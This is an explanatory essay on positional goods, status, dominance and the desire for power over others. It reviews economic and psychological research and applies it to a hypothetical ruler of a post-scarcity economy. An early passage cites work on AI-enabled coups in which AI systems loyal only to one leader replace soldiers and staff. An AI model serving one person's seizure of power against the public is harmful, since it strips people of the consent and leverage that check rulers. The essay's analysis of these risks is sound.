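# Status, dominance and positional desires that material abundance cannot satisfy

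## Which desires could remain when goods are unlimited?

A positional preference is a desire whose satisfaction depends on how one compares with others, whatever one has in absolute terms. Someone who wants the finest coat in the village is content only until a neighbour buys a finer one, while someone who just wants a warm coat is content whatever the neighbours wear. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have written about positional preferences for more than a century, often to ask why growing wealth disappoints the people who get it.

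In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes supposed that people a hundred years later would be eight times better off, and he split their needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of their fellows. They feel relative needs only when satisfying them "lifts us above" other people, and these needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general level. Keynes nevertheless concluded that humanity could solve its economic problem within a century. That may be true of food and shelter, but he offered little about the desire for superiority beyond the hope that people would see the love of money as a kind of illness once accumulating wealth no longer mattered socially. Even if they did, they could still seek superiority by other means, and Keynes did not say which they would turn to.

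### Rulers who need nobody

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to obey, workers to produce something to tax, and a ruling coalition (the small group whose joint support keeps a regime in power) to stay loyal. Advanced AI could end this dependence. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A small group with a large AI workforce could manage projects of that size without persuading anyone else that they were a good idea. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their people, because healthy people work better and pay more tax, but that reason disappears if AI companies provide nearly all the revenue. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the leaders of armies and civil services could likewise replace their staff with AI systems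 loyal only to them.

Suppose a person or small group, which we can call a post-scarcity ruler, holds secure power in an economy where machines supply nearly all goods at trivial cost. Such a ruler may never appear. 80,000 Hours lists forces that work against this concentration of power, including commercial competition, which could keep control of very capable AI widely distributed. If such a ruler does appear, the subjects have no labour worth withholding and the ruler can ignore their consent, so how the subjects live depends on what the ruler wants.

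We can distinguish four desires. The simplest is the desire for more goods, such as a family's desire for a warmer house. A warmer house is an absolute gain, meaning an improvement in someone's life measured without comparison to anyone else, and machines can provide one to any number of families.

A tennis player who wants to top the club's ladder wants a higher rank. Even if machines could give every member perfect rackets and endless coaching, only one member could be first. The player may care only about ordinal rank, the place in the order, and be happy to finish first by a single point, or may have a gap preference and want the runner-up to be far behind.

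The desire to control people is a separate one that could remain when goods are unlimited. For example, an office manager might insist that staff ask permission before leaving their desks, though it makes no difference to the work. Factories can make any number of locks and cameras, but this manager enjoys being obeyed, which requires people who have to obey.

People receive recognition when someone whose judgment they respect acknowledges them as people of worth. A young pianist, for example, hopes a teacher she admires will tell her she plays well. Factories cannot produce this recognition, but it is not scarce in the way that rank is, because two pianists can admire each other without either losing by it.

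Production can satisfy only one of the four desires, the desire for goods. But most real wishes combine more than one of them. Status, a person's standing in the eyes of others as shown by their respect and deference, usually involves both rank and recognition. Someone who wants a large house may want the rooms, other people's envy, or both.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Even some desire for goods would remain, because production cannot make every good plentiful. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, the economist Fred Hirsch (1976) argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. The argument is part of his book *Social Limits to Growth*, in which he divided the economy in two. The material economy covers physical goods and any service that machines can take over without making it worse. Its output per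 hour of labour keeps rising, so more people can have its products every year. The positional economy covers whatever is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense", or gets worse when too many people use it.

Hirsch coined the term "positional good" but never defined it neatly. Jens Jørund Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) reconstructs a definition from Hirsch's usage. By this definition, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

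The supply of a good can stay fixed for several reasons. The simplest is physical scarcity, as with Old Master paintings, which can't be added to because the painters are dead. Social scarcity comes from other people, and Hirsch described two kinds. In direct social scarcity, people value a good, such as a medal, because few have it, so handing out more destroys what people liked about it. In incidental social scarcity, people value a good for what it is, but crowding spoils it. A little-known fishing village, for example, loses its seclusion once enough tourists find it, even though the harbour is as pretty as before.

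The word "positional" fits because people get these goods by having more of something else than others do, usually money. Tyssedal imagines ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If all ten could have as much free schooling as they liked, seven would still end up in the unattractive jobs. Those seven may well be worse off, having studied longer for the same result, which is why Hirsch thought such competition wasteful as well as frustrating.

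Hirsch connected his two economies with a distinction from a 1958 essay by the economist Roy Harrod. Harrod separated democratic wealth, which everyone can have, from oligarchic wealth, which the majority could not have "in any circumstances whatever". He counted fine old paintings and homes in the choicest part of New York as oligarchic. He also counted mansions and private parks, because they took so much personal service to run.

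Obedient machines would move mansions and parks across Harrod's line, at least for owners who do not insist on human servants. Some of Hirsch's examples would move too. Tyssedal points out that a new road can relieve a jammed one and that rewilding can add countryside, given time. A post-scarcity economy would therefore shrink the positional economy considerably, but original paintings, the view from one particular hill and the top job would stay as scarce as ever. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology provided a small early example when it put its course materials online for anyone to use and stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. Donald Hirsch, the economist's son, recalls the episode in *Note Biografiche*. Anyone could copy the materials freely, but the number of places at MIT did not change.

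### One term with three meanings

Later writers have used "positional good" for rather different things, and the differences matter for what a ruler would do to other people. *Social Limits to Growth*, by the politician Caroline Lucas and the economist Tim Jackson (2017), is typical of popular usage. They contrast an apple, which people eat because it tastes good, with a beautiful view, a famous painting or a position of leadership, which they say people value partly because not everyone can have them. This is right for leadership but doubtful for the view, which would be just as beautiful if everybody had one.

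Tyssedal separates three concepts of a positional good, and a place at an elite school fits all of them. For Hirsch, the place is positional because such places are few and nobody can add many without making them less elite. The economist Robert Frank counts a good as positional when its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of its kind, and parents judge how good a school is by comparing it with other schools. For the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, a good is positional when its value to its owner depends on where the owner stands in the distribution of that good. Elite schooling fits this definition because it wins its owner a job only if rivals have less of it.

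Other goods are positional under some definitions but not others. Access to the seashore is positional for Hirsch because coastline is limited, but not for Frank, because people enjoy the sea without comparing it to anything. Headphones are positional for Frank because a pair sounds worse once its owner has tried a better one, even though factories can make as many as anyone wants. Health is positional for Brighouse and Swift because a healthier candidate has an edge in competing for jobs, though people value health mainly for its own sake.

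Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's concept is more basic than Brighouse and Swift's, because people compete for schooling when good jobs are few, and cutting everyone's schooling would not create another good job. This is convincing for schooling, but Frank's concern with comparison may matter more for a ruler. Someone who wants the coast in order to swim needs access to it, but has no reason to mind if everyone else is rich inland. A ruler who wants the largest palace in the country does have a reason to mind, because machines could build a palace for every household, and any palace as large or larger would frustrate that desire. First place is in fixed supply, and Frank says the laws of simple arithmetic make this inescapable. It is therefore clearest to keep "positional good" for Hirsch's goods in fixed supply, and to say that the ruler has a positional preference.

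Palaces also illustrate the oldest of these ideas, conspicuous consumption, which Thorstein Veblen described in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) as buying things to display standing rather than to use them. The display works only while other people cannot easily copy it. If machines make silk free, wearing it no longer shows standing, and those who wore it for display must find another sign of rank or stop others from wearing it. Rulers can do that with a sumptuary law, which limits what people of a given rank may wear, eat, own or build. Such a law deliberately makes a plentiful good scarce again, and it is one way a ruler's positional preference could deprive subjects of goods that the economy could easily supply.

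### Rank by force and rank by admiration

How much a desire for rank harms other people also depends on how the ruler gets the rank. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance, which rests on "force or force threat", from prestige, which is "freely conferred deference". They argued that people who copied the most successful members of a group did better than people who copied at random, but had to stay close to their models to copy well. They gained that closeness through flattery and small services. Newcomers could then see who was receiving deference and start by copying them. On this account, prestige is deference that learners give in exchange for access to know-how and can stop giving.

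*Dominance in humans* (Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) defines dominance through coercive control over costs and benefits, so a person who controls what others need can dominate them without physical force. The most recent restatement of the distinction between dominance and prestige, *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (Tracy and Witkower, 2026), treats them as largely independent and both effective ways to gain status. One person can also have both. Fame may bring wealth and office, as Chen Zeng and colleagues observe, and office brings the power to punish.

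Experiments and simulations in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* indicate that people follow prestigious individuals readily enough that a few come to lead a group's decisions, in hierarchies that are "autocratic yet non-coercive". But followers who defer freely can also stop deferring, which gives leaders a reason to treat them well.

Subordinates have limited dominance through what Chen Zeng and colleagues call leverage. When they provide help that nobody can force out of them, they can threaten to withhold it or leave. Leverage makes hierarchies flatter in great apes and probably in humans, who depend on one another for food, child-rearing and war. Subordinates can also band together, and weapons that kill from a distance made a bully much easier to remove.

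Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, found evidence of this check in four rural Colombian communities. They asked 496 people whom they considered prestigious or dominant, then had them play games in which they could give money to named neighbours, take it from them, or pay to reduce what they had. Neighbours gave more to prestigious people than to others, and took from them and punished them less often. Dominant people also had more friends and received more gifts, perhaps because some of them held local authority, but neighbours feared and distrusted them and singled them out for taking and punishment. On balance, dominance did them more harm than good. However, the players' choices were anonymous, and Redhead and colleagues add that curbing a dominant person who has institutional power may be slow, difficult or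 impossible. A post-scarcity ruler is the extreme case, because the ruler needs no help that subjects could withhold and is guarded by machines. The finding that dominance is a poor strategy among Colombian villagers is therefore very weak evidence about whether it would be one for such a ruler.

### Wanting rank for itself, or for what it brings

Whether the ruler would still want rank with every material need met depends on what the rank was for. A job applicant cares what the interviewer thinks because the job depends on it, and may or may not care about the opinion for its own sake. The economist Andrew Postlewaite gives this example in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* (1997). He also describes a model, built with Hal Cole and George Mailath, in which people come to care about rank even though they have no taste for it. They care only about what they and their children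 consume. Couples share their wealth, and the wealthiest women marry the wealthiest men. Everyone therefore saves more to climb the wealth ranking and marry well, and an observer would think they valued rank for its own sake. If the marriage custom changes so that men inherit their rank regardless of wealth, the same people save less.

If goods are unlimited in that model, a richer spouse adds nothing to anyone's consumption, so the reason to seek higher rank disappears. Abundance should therefore weaken an instrumental desire for rank, because people no longer need rank to get goods.

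Material abundance would not satisfy someone who wants rank for itself. Postlewaite thinks the evolutionary case for such a taste is compelling. Among apes, high-ranking animals get more food and more mates, so selection would have favoured individuals who strove to rise, just as it favoured a liking for sweet food when food was scarce. The taste persists after it stops being useful, just as people's mouths water at a plate of foie gras whether or not this serves any purpose. Telling a ruler that rank no longer brings extra food would therefore do little to weaken the desire for it.

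The argument makes an innate taste for rank plausible but doesn't measure it, and Postlewaite prefers models that leave it out, because an economist who may add any desire to a model can explain any behaviour. *Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive* provides some direct evidence. In its experiment, some people on a flat wage paid to sabotage others' output, although they had no money to gain. Postlewaite also doubts that evolution settled what counts as rank. Strength and speed might matter to people by nature, but university degrees surely do not, and societies differ in what they admire. What a ruler counts as rank could matter to the people ruled as much as how strongly the ruler desires it, because a ruler who wants to be the greatest patron of music in history is much easier to live under than one who measures greatness by how many people submit.

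Abundance also leaves some instrumental reasons to seek rank. People no longer need rank to get goods that machines can make, but it still brings a wide choice of spouses, first claim on coastal land, and safety from rivals. Safety may be the most important of these, since a frightened ruler could hold people down without enjoying it. A post-scarcity ruler has secure power by definition, but could still feel insecure.

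## How much do people care about rank for its own sake?

Researchers can test whether people want rank itself by asking them to choose between being richer and being richer than others. For *Is More Always Better?* (1998), the economist Sara Solnick and the public-health researcher David Hemenway surveyed students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between an imaginary world where they earned $50,000 a year and everyone else earned $25,000, and one where they earned $100,000 and everyone else earned $200,000. About half chose the first, even though prices were the same in both worlds and the second therefore offered twice the purchasing power.

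When Solnick and Hemenway offered similar choices about other things, respondents were most willing to accept less to be ahead in physical attractiveness, intelligence or praise from a supervisor, and least willing to do so for vacation time. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), a review of social science research, notes that people tend to care about relative position in things that others can see and judge them by. For example, an expensive car raises its owner's standing more than a safe one does.

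In a second survey by Solnick and Hemenway, published in 2005, health and safety were among the things people were least willing to trade for rank. Respondents also cared less about rank when the choice concerned something bad, such as unpleasant dental procedures. According to the extracts in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, age, gender and income did not significantly affect the answers. If money gradually satisfied the desire for rank, better-off respondents should have chosen rank less often, but an ordinary survey includes too few rich people to test that properly.

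Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the survey in France with mostly consistent results. We can't learn much from either survey about how far ahead people want to be. The University of Vermont, where Solnick taught, summarized her later research as showing that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", which sounds more like caring about rank than about the size of the gap.

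All these choices are hypothetical, so the answers may overstate how much people care about rank. Respondents don't actually lose the $50,000 they give up on a questionnaire, and many migrants make the opposite choice in real life when they leave a poor country, where they ranked quite high, for a rich one where they start near the bottom. The answers could also understate how much people care, since some may be embarrassed to admit that they would like their neighbours to be poorer.

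A more serious problem is that respondents may have had sensible material reasons for choosing rank. Someone who earns twice as much as everyone else can outbid them for a house by the lake, even if respondents are told that prices are the same. Praise from a supervisor helps an employee more when rivals for promotion get less of it. The surveys therefore don't show why many people say they want to be ahead.

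### Four tests of a fundamental motive

Psychologists have approached the question by looking at how people behave, and how well they live, when their status rises or falls. Anderson and colleagues define status much as Henrich and Gil-White defined prestige, and they leave out studies of dominance and power. They call a motive fundamental if it passes four tests:

- Satisfying or frustrating it affects people's health and well-being in the long run, beyond a passing mood.
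- It leads to many kinds of behaviour, in many settings.
- It does not derive from another motive, in the way that a desire for ice cream derives from hunger.
- People have it whatever their culture, age, gender or personality.

Plenty of evidence links status to well-being. People who had more respect from their peers in friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods were happier, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45, which is large for this sort of research. In a study that followed business students into their first jobs, well-being rose among those who had more standing with their new colleagues than with their old classmates, and fell among those who had less. Status may also affect physical health. When a researcher exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus, those who rated their own standing in their community as low were more likely to develop an infection.

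People also go to some trouble over status. In one company, all the vice-presidents had one-pen desk sets until one of them got a two-pen set. Within four days, they all had three-pen sets. In a survey, seven in ten office workers said they would give up a raise for a grander job title. The threat of losing status can also be very unpleasant. In a review of 208 studies, stressful tasks raised levels of the hormone cortisol more than three times as much when other people could judge the performance.

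On the fourth test, Anderson and colleagues admit that cross-cultural research is scarce, though the existing research supports them. The widest study covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that people who felt respected were happier in every region. However, it measured respect by whether people felt treated with respect and whether they felt proud of something, which is closer to recognition than to rank.

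The third test matters most here, and Anderson and colleagues apply it mainly to one rival explanation, that people seek status in order to be liked. They make a good case against it. Status still predicted happiness and self-esteem after researchers controlled for how accepted people felt. In a set of experiments, people who heard that their group had nominated them as leader thought better of themselves, whether or not they felt more accepted. People also do things that win them respect but make them somewhat less popular, such as refusing to ask for help.

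But status might bring more than being liked. Anderson and colleagues say that high-status people also get more influence and better access to scarce resources, so people could want status for those reasons and still pass the test. The fact that status makes people happier doesn't show that they want it for its own sake, because its benefits might be what makes them happy. Better evidence, which the review mentions in only one sentence, comes from an experiment in five countries where people gave up some chance of winning money to win applause. Applause from strangers in a laboratory brings no material benefit, so at least some of these people probably wanted it for itself. How much they would give up varied by country.

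The review makes a strong case that nearly everyone cares about being respected, but it offers less evidence on how many people need to stand above others. In one of the studies it covers, 88% of participants wanted the first or second place in a laboratory group, but only 55% wanted to be at or near the top of groups they really belonged to. Some of those who chose a lower place thought the group expected it of them, so they may have been modest for tactical reasons.

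### Wanting what others cannot have

Economists have used people's willingness to pay to look for a desire to be above others. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) proposes that people value a thing more when someone else badly wants it but cannot have it.

In their model, the worth of a good to its owner has two parts. The first is the owner's own liking for it, *v*. The second is a bonus that depends on the people who have no chance to get it. If the keenest of those people values the good at *w*, and *w* is greater than *v*, the total worth to the owner is

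*v* + α(*w* − *v*),

where α measures how strongly the owner seeks superiority. Suppose Ann likes a print enough to pay $4 for it, Ben would pay $10 but is not allowed to buy one, and Ann's α is one half. The print is then worth $4 plus half of $6, or $7, to Ann. If Ben could buy one too, or liked it less than she does, it would be worth only $4 to her. Buyers who do not know how keen the others are have to estimate the bonus.

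Imas and Madarász tested this in four experiments with real purchases. In the first, 118 people from a university pool met in groups of four, six or eight, and each could buy a T-shirt made specially for the laboratory. They wrote down the most they would pay, the experimenter drew a price at random, and everyone whose maximum was higher than that price bought a shirt at that price. People had no reason to misstate their maximum, because it determined whether they bought a shirt but not what they paid. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die in front of everyone to pick one to three people who could not buy. The median maximum was $2.50 when everyone could buy, and $5 among those still allowed to buy when others were excluded.

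The second experiment was an auction of a single shirt, with 274 people. Removing some bidders at random raised the average bid by $0.78, although auctions with fewer bidders normally produce lower bids. The average bid across the whole experiment was $1.41. Removing the people who had said they wanted the shirt least had a much weaker effect. This fits the model, because the winner was then not keeping the shirt from anyone who wanted it more.

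People in these first two experiments sat in the same room, so they might have wanted to impress each other. Imas and Madarász therefore ran the other two online, among anonymous strangers, and sold prints of a painting that one of them had made. In the third experiment, each of 446 buyers was grouped with three other people. The buyers said what they would pay for a print if one, two or all three of the others each had a 50% chance of being barred from buying one. Buyers who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did offered $3.67 on average when one person might be barred, 32 cents more when two might be and 68 cents more when all three might be. Buyers who knew that the others wanted it no more than they did offered no more as that number rose.

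Conspicuous consumption, the usual explanation of why people pay extra for exclusive things, does not explain this well. Nobody in the group could see who had bought a print, and a coin toss that stops a stranger from buying one is no evidence of the buyer's wealth or taste. Visitors to the buyer's home would see the same print however the coins landed. The coin tosses also had nothing to do with the print's quality. Buyers named their prices before the computer tossed any coins, so they were not simply pleased to have been lucky.

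The desire for superiority was common but far from universal. Among buyers who knew that the others were at least as keen, 51% offered more as the number of coins rose, 29% offered the same and 20% offered less. But 26% of the buyers with less keen companions also offered more, although under the model they had no reason to, so perhaps only half of the 51% were seeking superiority.

In the fourth experiment, 100 people named the price they would pay for the print if all of them could buy it, and the price they would pay if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median rose from $4 in the first case to $6 in the second. Because people saw the two cases side by side, they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The third experiment largely avoids this problem by comparing keen and less keen companions. But the fourth comes closest to a post-scarcity economy, because the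 seller could have had a print made for everybody. Even so, if each print cost at least $2 to supply, the seller would have made more profit by turning 40 people away. A ruler who also valued things more when other people couldn't have them could have a reason to pass sumptuary laws, even without caring about display.

### Paying to make others poorer

The buyers in these experiments paid more for a print when a computer had kept it from a stranger, but they did not choose to deprive the stranger of it. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, gave people that choice.

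Their main experiment had 116 participants, mostly students, who sat in groups of four with screens between them. All of them won money by betting. Two players in each group also received extra money, and everyone knew this was only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. The favoured players then had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player could then "burn" anyone else's money by paying between 2p and 25p of their own for each pound destroyed. The decisions were anonymous, and nobody could make money by burning.

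Neither a purely selfish player nor a kind one would pay to burn other players' money, but 62.5% of players did, and the average player lost nearly half of what they had. The share was almost the same after Zizzo and Oswald excluded players who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. They had expected a price of 25p per pound burned to deter most people, but it did not.

Most players burned the richest person's money at least as heavily as the next richest person's. People would do this if they resented having others above them, but it could also reflect a wish for fairness. Players without the extra money considered whether others had won their money by betting or received it as a gift, which someone who cared only about rank would have no reason to do. Some players with the extra money seem to have burned other people's money because they expected others to burn theirs.

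Later experiments removed some of these other motives. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo let every player decide whom to burn but carried out the decisions of only one, chosen at random. A player whose decisions counted could lose nothing to the others, so there was little reason to hit back in advance. Almost half the players still burned, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), the economists Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh also removed the inequality. Their players had equal amounts of money and nothing to gain by destroying each other's. When some money might also be destroyed at random, so that victims could not know whom to blame, players destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions.

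Envy cannot explain that result, since nobody was ahead. The simplest explanation is that some people enjoy doing harm or ending up ahead of others when they can get away with it. That is a reason to worry about rulers whom nobody can punish. But shame might restrain a ruler more than it restrained the players, because they could hide and a ruler who deprives a whole country cannot.

The burning of richer players' money is weaker evidence about rulers, because most of it came from people who did not want to be below somebody, and a ruler is already above everyone. People can dislike being at the bottom without wanting as strongly to keep others there.

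### Income rank and satisfaction with life

If people value rank, a higher rank should make them more satisfied. Boyce, Brown and Moore, in *Money and Happiness* (2010), tested whether people's satisfaction with life depends on how much they earn or on how many others earn less. They used 86,679 survey answers from about 12,000 British adults, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 between 1997 and 2004.

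They measured rank as

*R* = (*i* − 1)/(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of people in the group and *i* − 1 is the number who earn less than the person in question. *R* is 0 for the lowest earner and 1 for the highest, and it measures only ordinal rank.

Boyce and colleagues found that income and income rank each predicted satisfaction when used separately. When they included both in one calculation, along with age, education, marital status and other circumstances, rank still predicted satisfaction but income did not. The highest earners were about 0.3 standard deviations more satisfied than the lowest. Results were similar when they ranked people only against others of the same region, age group, or gender and education. People also seemed to compare themselves more with higher earners than with lower earners, because the calculation fitted best when each person above counted 1.75 times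 as much as each person below.

Boyce and colleagues conclude that economic growth might not make people any happier, since it cannot create more rank. The evidence for this is rather thin. Rank and people's other circumstances explained 8.38% of the variation in satisfaction, while income and the same circumstances explained 8.26%. In any one year, a person's rank in the whole sample is just their income on a different scale, so the two are hard to separate. Using smaller comparison groups helps, but Boyce and colleagues had to guess whom people compare themselves with.

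The effect also shrank to 0.06 standard deviations when Boyce and colleagues followed the same people from year to year, so much of the original association may reflect lasting differences between people. For instance, cheerful people may earn more. The researchers also acknowledge that people who know they rank high may give themselves a higher score without feeling any better.

In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the broader claim about growth. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied on average, and they found no level of wealth beyond which this stops. If only rank within a country mattered, average satisfaction should be about the same everywhere. More plausibly, both income and rank matter, and the British data were not good enough to show the effect of income.

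Even a solid result would not prove that people want rank for its own sake. High earners may be satisfied by the things they get, such as the best houses and the most sought-after school places, which are positional goods in Hirsch's sense.

### From small stakes to vast power

The low stakes in these experiments are partly an advantage, because they make material benefits a poor explanation for why people pay for rank or exclusion. A laboratory T-shirt or a stranger's disappointment does not help anyone's career. The experiments of Imas and Madarász are therefore better evidence of a desire for superiority in itself than the surveys are, even though the sums are tiny.

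But small stakes also make it easy to indulge a whim. Someone who burns a few pounds of a student's winnings might be horrified at the thought of making a family homeless, and no experimenter could ethically test this. A ruler with obedient machines could do immense harm by depriving millions of people, and it could cost the ruler as small a share of their wealth as 68 cents cost a buyer of the print. We would need to know whether people hold back as the harm to others grows, even when they give up little themselves. None of these experiments varied the harm on anything like that scale.

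Averages are also a poor guide when one person or a small group rules. In the third experiment by Imas and Madarász, one buyer in five became less willing to pay as more people lost the chance to buy. A country ruled by that buyer would be very different from a country ruled by someone in the 51%. Rulers are not a random sample either, because people who care a great deal about rank are more likely to compete for it. Studies of millionaires and experiments on power look at people or situations somewhat more like those found in government by a few.

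Having status seems to make people care more about keeping it. Anderson and colleagues report that students with high standing in their dormitories, and army recruits who ranked high among their peers, had stronger stress responses than others when they had to perform in front of people who might judge them badly. In another experiment, participants told to play an eminent person in a negotiation became more concerned with whether the other side respected them. However, a ruler with secure power might have much less to fear than a student, who can quickly lose the respect of a dormitory.

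All the participants also still needed money. Nobody has yet been able to study people who had everything machines could make and no reason to think they would ever lose it. A ruler in that position might turn to rank because there is little else left to want, or might lose interest in it, as people often do with things they can have whenever they like.

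## Do people want power over others for itself?

A nurse who goes freelance because she is tired of taking orders wants autonomy, which is freedom from other people's control. A hobbyist who designs every inch of a model railway wants control over outcomes. An office manager who makes staff ask permission to leave their desks wants control over people. All three might say they want more power, but only the manager needs subordinates. With good enough machines, a person living alone could have both complete autonomy and control over outcomes.

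Most jobs that carry power offer all of these at once, and a higher salary too, so we can't tell what people want from power by watching them compete for promotion. Economists have instead run experiments in which people can pay to get or keep the right to decide something.

### Paying to stay in charge

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested whether people give up authority when they would earn more without it. Their 504 participants were mostly students in Zurich. In the main game, a boss and a subordinate had to choose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one paid the boss 40 points, another paid the subordinate 40 points, and 33 paid nothing. Each player could pay for a chance to see all the cards, and paying more raised that chance. The subordinate then recommended a card, and whoever was in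 charge made the choice.

Before the search, the boss could hand the choice over to the subordinate. A subordinate in charge had more reason to search, because nobody could overrule him. In some versions of the game, the subordinate's favourite card also gave the boss 35 points, so the extra searching was worth more to the boss than the right to choose. In one of these versions, a boss could expect 25.6 points after handing over and 23.3 after keeping control, if both players searched as much as was profitable. But bosses handed over in only about 40% of the cases where doing so would have raised their expected points. Most of them would have gained by handing over even on their own predictions of how hard the subordinates would search, so undue pessimism about subordinates doesn't explain their reluctance.

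Bosses seem to have disliked it when subordinates overruled them. Some bosses handed over control, saw the cards, and then watched the subordinate pick a different one from their own favourite. They were less likely to hand over control in the next round than bosses who had handed it over, seen nothing, and received the same payment from the same card. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep control partly to avoid regret, because a boss who has seen the cards knows exactly what she could have had.

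Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to measure how much people value the right to decide beyond any benefit it brings them. They found that a large majority of participants valued it for its own sake, but acknowledged that people might have wanted to affect someone else's pay or might just have disliked having someone else affect theirs. Only the first motive would give a ruler whom nobody can overrule a reason to keep control over other people.

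### Deciding what a stranger gets

Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, separated these motives with a game in which nobody else could control the player's pay. The player and a stranger would each get $12.30, but the player could pay up to $2 to set the stranger's pay anywhere between nothing and $16.30. The 288 participants, students at Pennsylvania State University, all chose as if they were the player in charge, without knowing whether they were. They never learned what anyone else had chosen, so nobody could expect thanks or revenge.

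Some people might pay because they want the stranger to have more money, or less. To test this, Pikulina and Tergiman offered the same payoffs again as fixed packages. A student who had paid $1 to give the stranger $16.30 now chose either $11.30 for herself and $16.30 for the stranger, or $12.30 each. She should give up the dollar again if she cared about how much the stranger got, but keep it if she had paid for the pleasure of deciding.

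Almost two thirds of the students paid to set the stranger's pay at least once. Pikulina and Tergiman classified the 178 students who behaved consistently, meaning they paid up to a certain price and never above it. About 48% would not pay in either part. Another 27.5% paid to decide but would not pay for the same result as a fixed package, and 4.5% would pay for the package but paid more to decide for themselves. These last two groups, about 32% in total, liked having power over the stranger's pay. Pikulina and Tergiman report that 36% had preferences about power, but this includes the 4% who disliked it.

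More than half of the students in the 27.5% group were willing to give up at least $1.25, about a tenth of their pay. Pikulina and Tergiman then changed the game and ran it with new participants to find out what such people enjoyed.

| What a player could pay for | Consistent players | Share who would pay to decide but not for the result | Average highest price they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a stranger's pay between $0 and $16.30 | 178 | 27.5% | $1.08 |
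| Setting a stranger's pay between $0 and $12.30 | 48 | 20.8% | $0.60 |
| Setting a charity's payment between $0 and $16.30 | 50 | 4.0% | $0.25 |
| Having a computer set a stranger's pay at random | 47 | 2.1% | $0.75 |

Players wanted to choose the stranger's pay themselves, and hardly any would pay to have a computer change it at random. Hardly any seem to have paid for the pleasure of setting a charity's payment either, which suggests that they wanted control over a person and not just over an outcome. This second result is less conclusive, because some players may have cared more about how much the charity received, and Pikulina and Tergiman would then have put them in a different group.

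The version with a limit of $12.30 most resembles life under a post-scarcity ruler. Players could no longer make the stranger richer, just as a ruler can add little to the wealth of people whose machines already provide nearly everything. Players who paid for power could only cut the stranger's pay or leave it alone. Ten of the 48 consistent players still liked having that power, although they would pay less for it.

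### What people do with the power they buy

In the original game, the students who liked power for itself gave the stranger $9.91 on average, less than the $12.30 the stranger would have received if the students had not paid. Students who cared about the stranger's pay gave $16.04. But the students who liked power gave anything from almost nothing to the maximum, and when they faced the same decision twice at no cost to themselves, only 41% gave the same amount both times. Most of them seem to have cared little about how much the stranger got, as long as they chose the amount.

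Enjoyment of power may also explain the money-burning experiments by Zizzo and Oswald and by Abbink and Sadrieh, in which people could use their power over others only by making them poorer. Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that some of those who burned money may have looked spiteful when they actually enjoyed deciding. Their own results partly support this. Players often paid to leave the stranger with less than themselves, but when they saw the same outcomes again as fixed packages, they turned down 72% of them.

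Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, studied how people use power by letting 193 University of Arizona students spend up to $2 on it. Each dollar let them change a partner's pay by up to a set amount, which ranged from 25 cents to $4 across rounds. In some rounds they could only raise the partner's pay, in others they could only cut it, and in the rest they could do either. Of the students, 28% bought power repeatedly and never cut anyone's pay, 10% bought it repeatedly and never raised anyone's, and 37% bought it repeatedly and both raised and cut pay. The remaining 24% bought power no more than once.

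Many students bought more power than they used. Even in rounds where they could both raise and cut the partner's pay, they left an average of 13% of the available change unused, though they could have made the same change for less money. They also spent about the same whether or not the partner would learn what they had done. This makes status an unlikely motive, because a partner who doesn't know about the decision cannot respect or fear the person who made it.

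In another version, students could buy control only over their partner's "points", which were worth nothing. Many bought as much of this control as they had bought over money, perhaps because they liked power for itself, or perhaps because they were bored. In Gidseg's game, a student who bought no power had nothing more to do in that round. Pikulina and Tergiman had everyone type something after each decision, partly to prevent people from paying for power because they were bored. Gidseg's results are therefore better evidence about what people do with power than about how many want it.

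The 10% who only ever cut their partner's pay are the most worrying group. Those among them who had already played for money bought much less power when it affected only worthless points, so doing harm was probably part of the attraction. But this group is small, and on average, students with power made their partners slightly richer.

### A test in six countries

Students may not be typical. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) reports a larger online test with 1,800 people in Britain, Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal and the United States. Each person first chose how to divide money between two strangers. One option gave each stranger 2,000 points, worth about £1.67. The second option gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that the researchers varied from round to round, to find two options that the person liked equally.

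They then offered the person those two options for two new strangers. The person could choose between them or let another participant choose. In some rounds the person lost points by choosing, and in others they earned a bonus. Letting someone else choose left their own pay unchanged. Someone who likes both options equally has no reason to care which one the strangers get, so anyone who gives up points to choose must value choosing.

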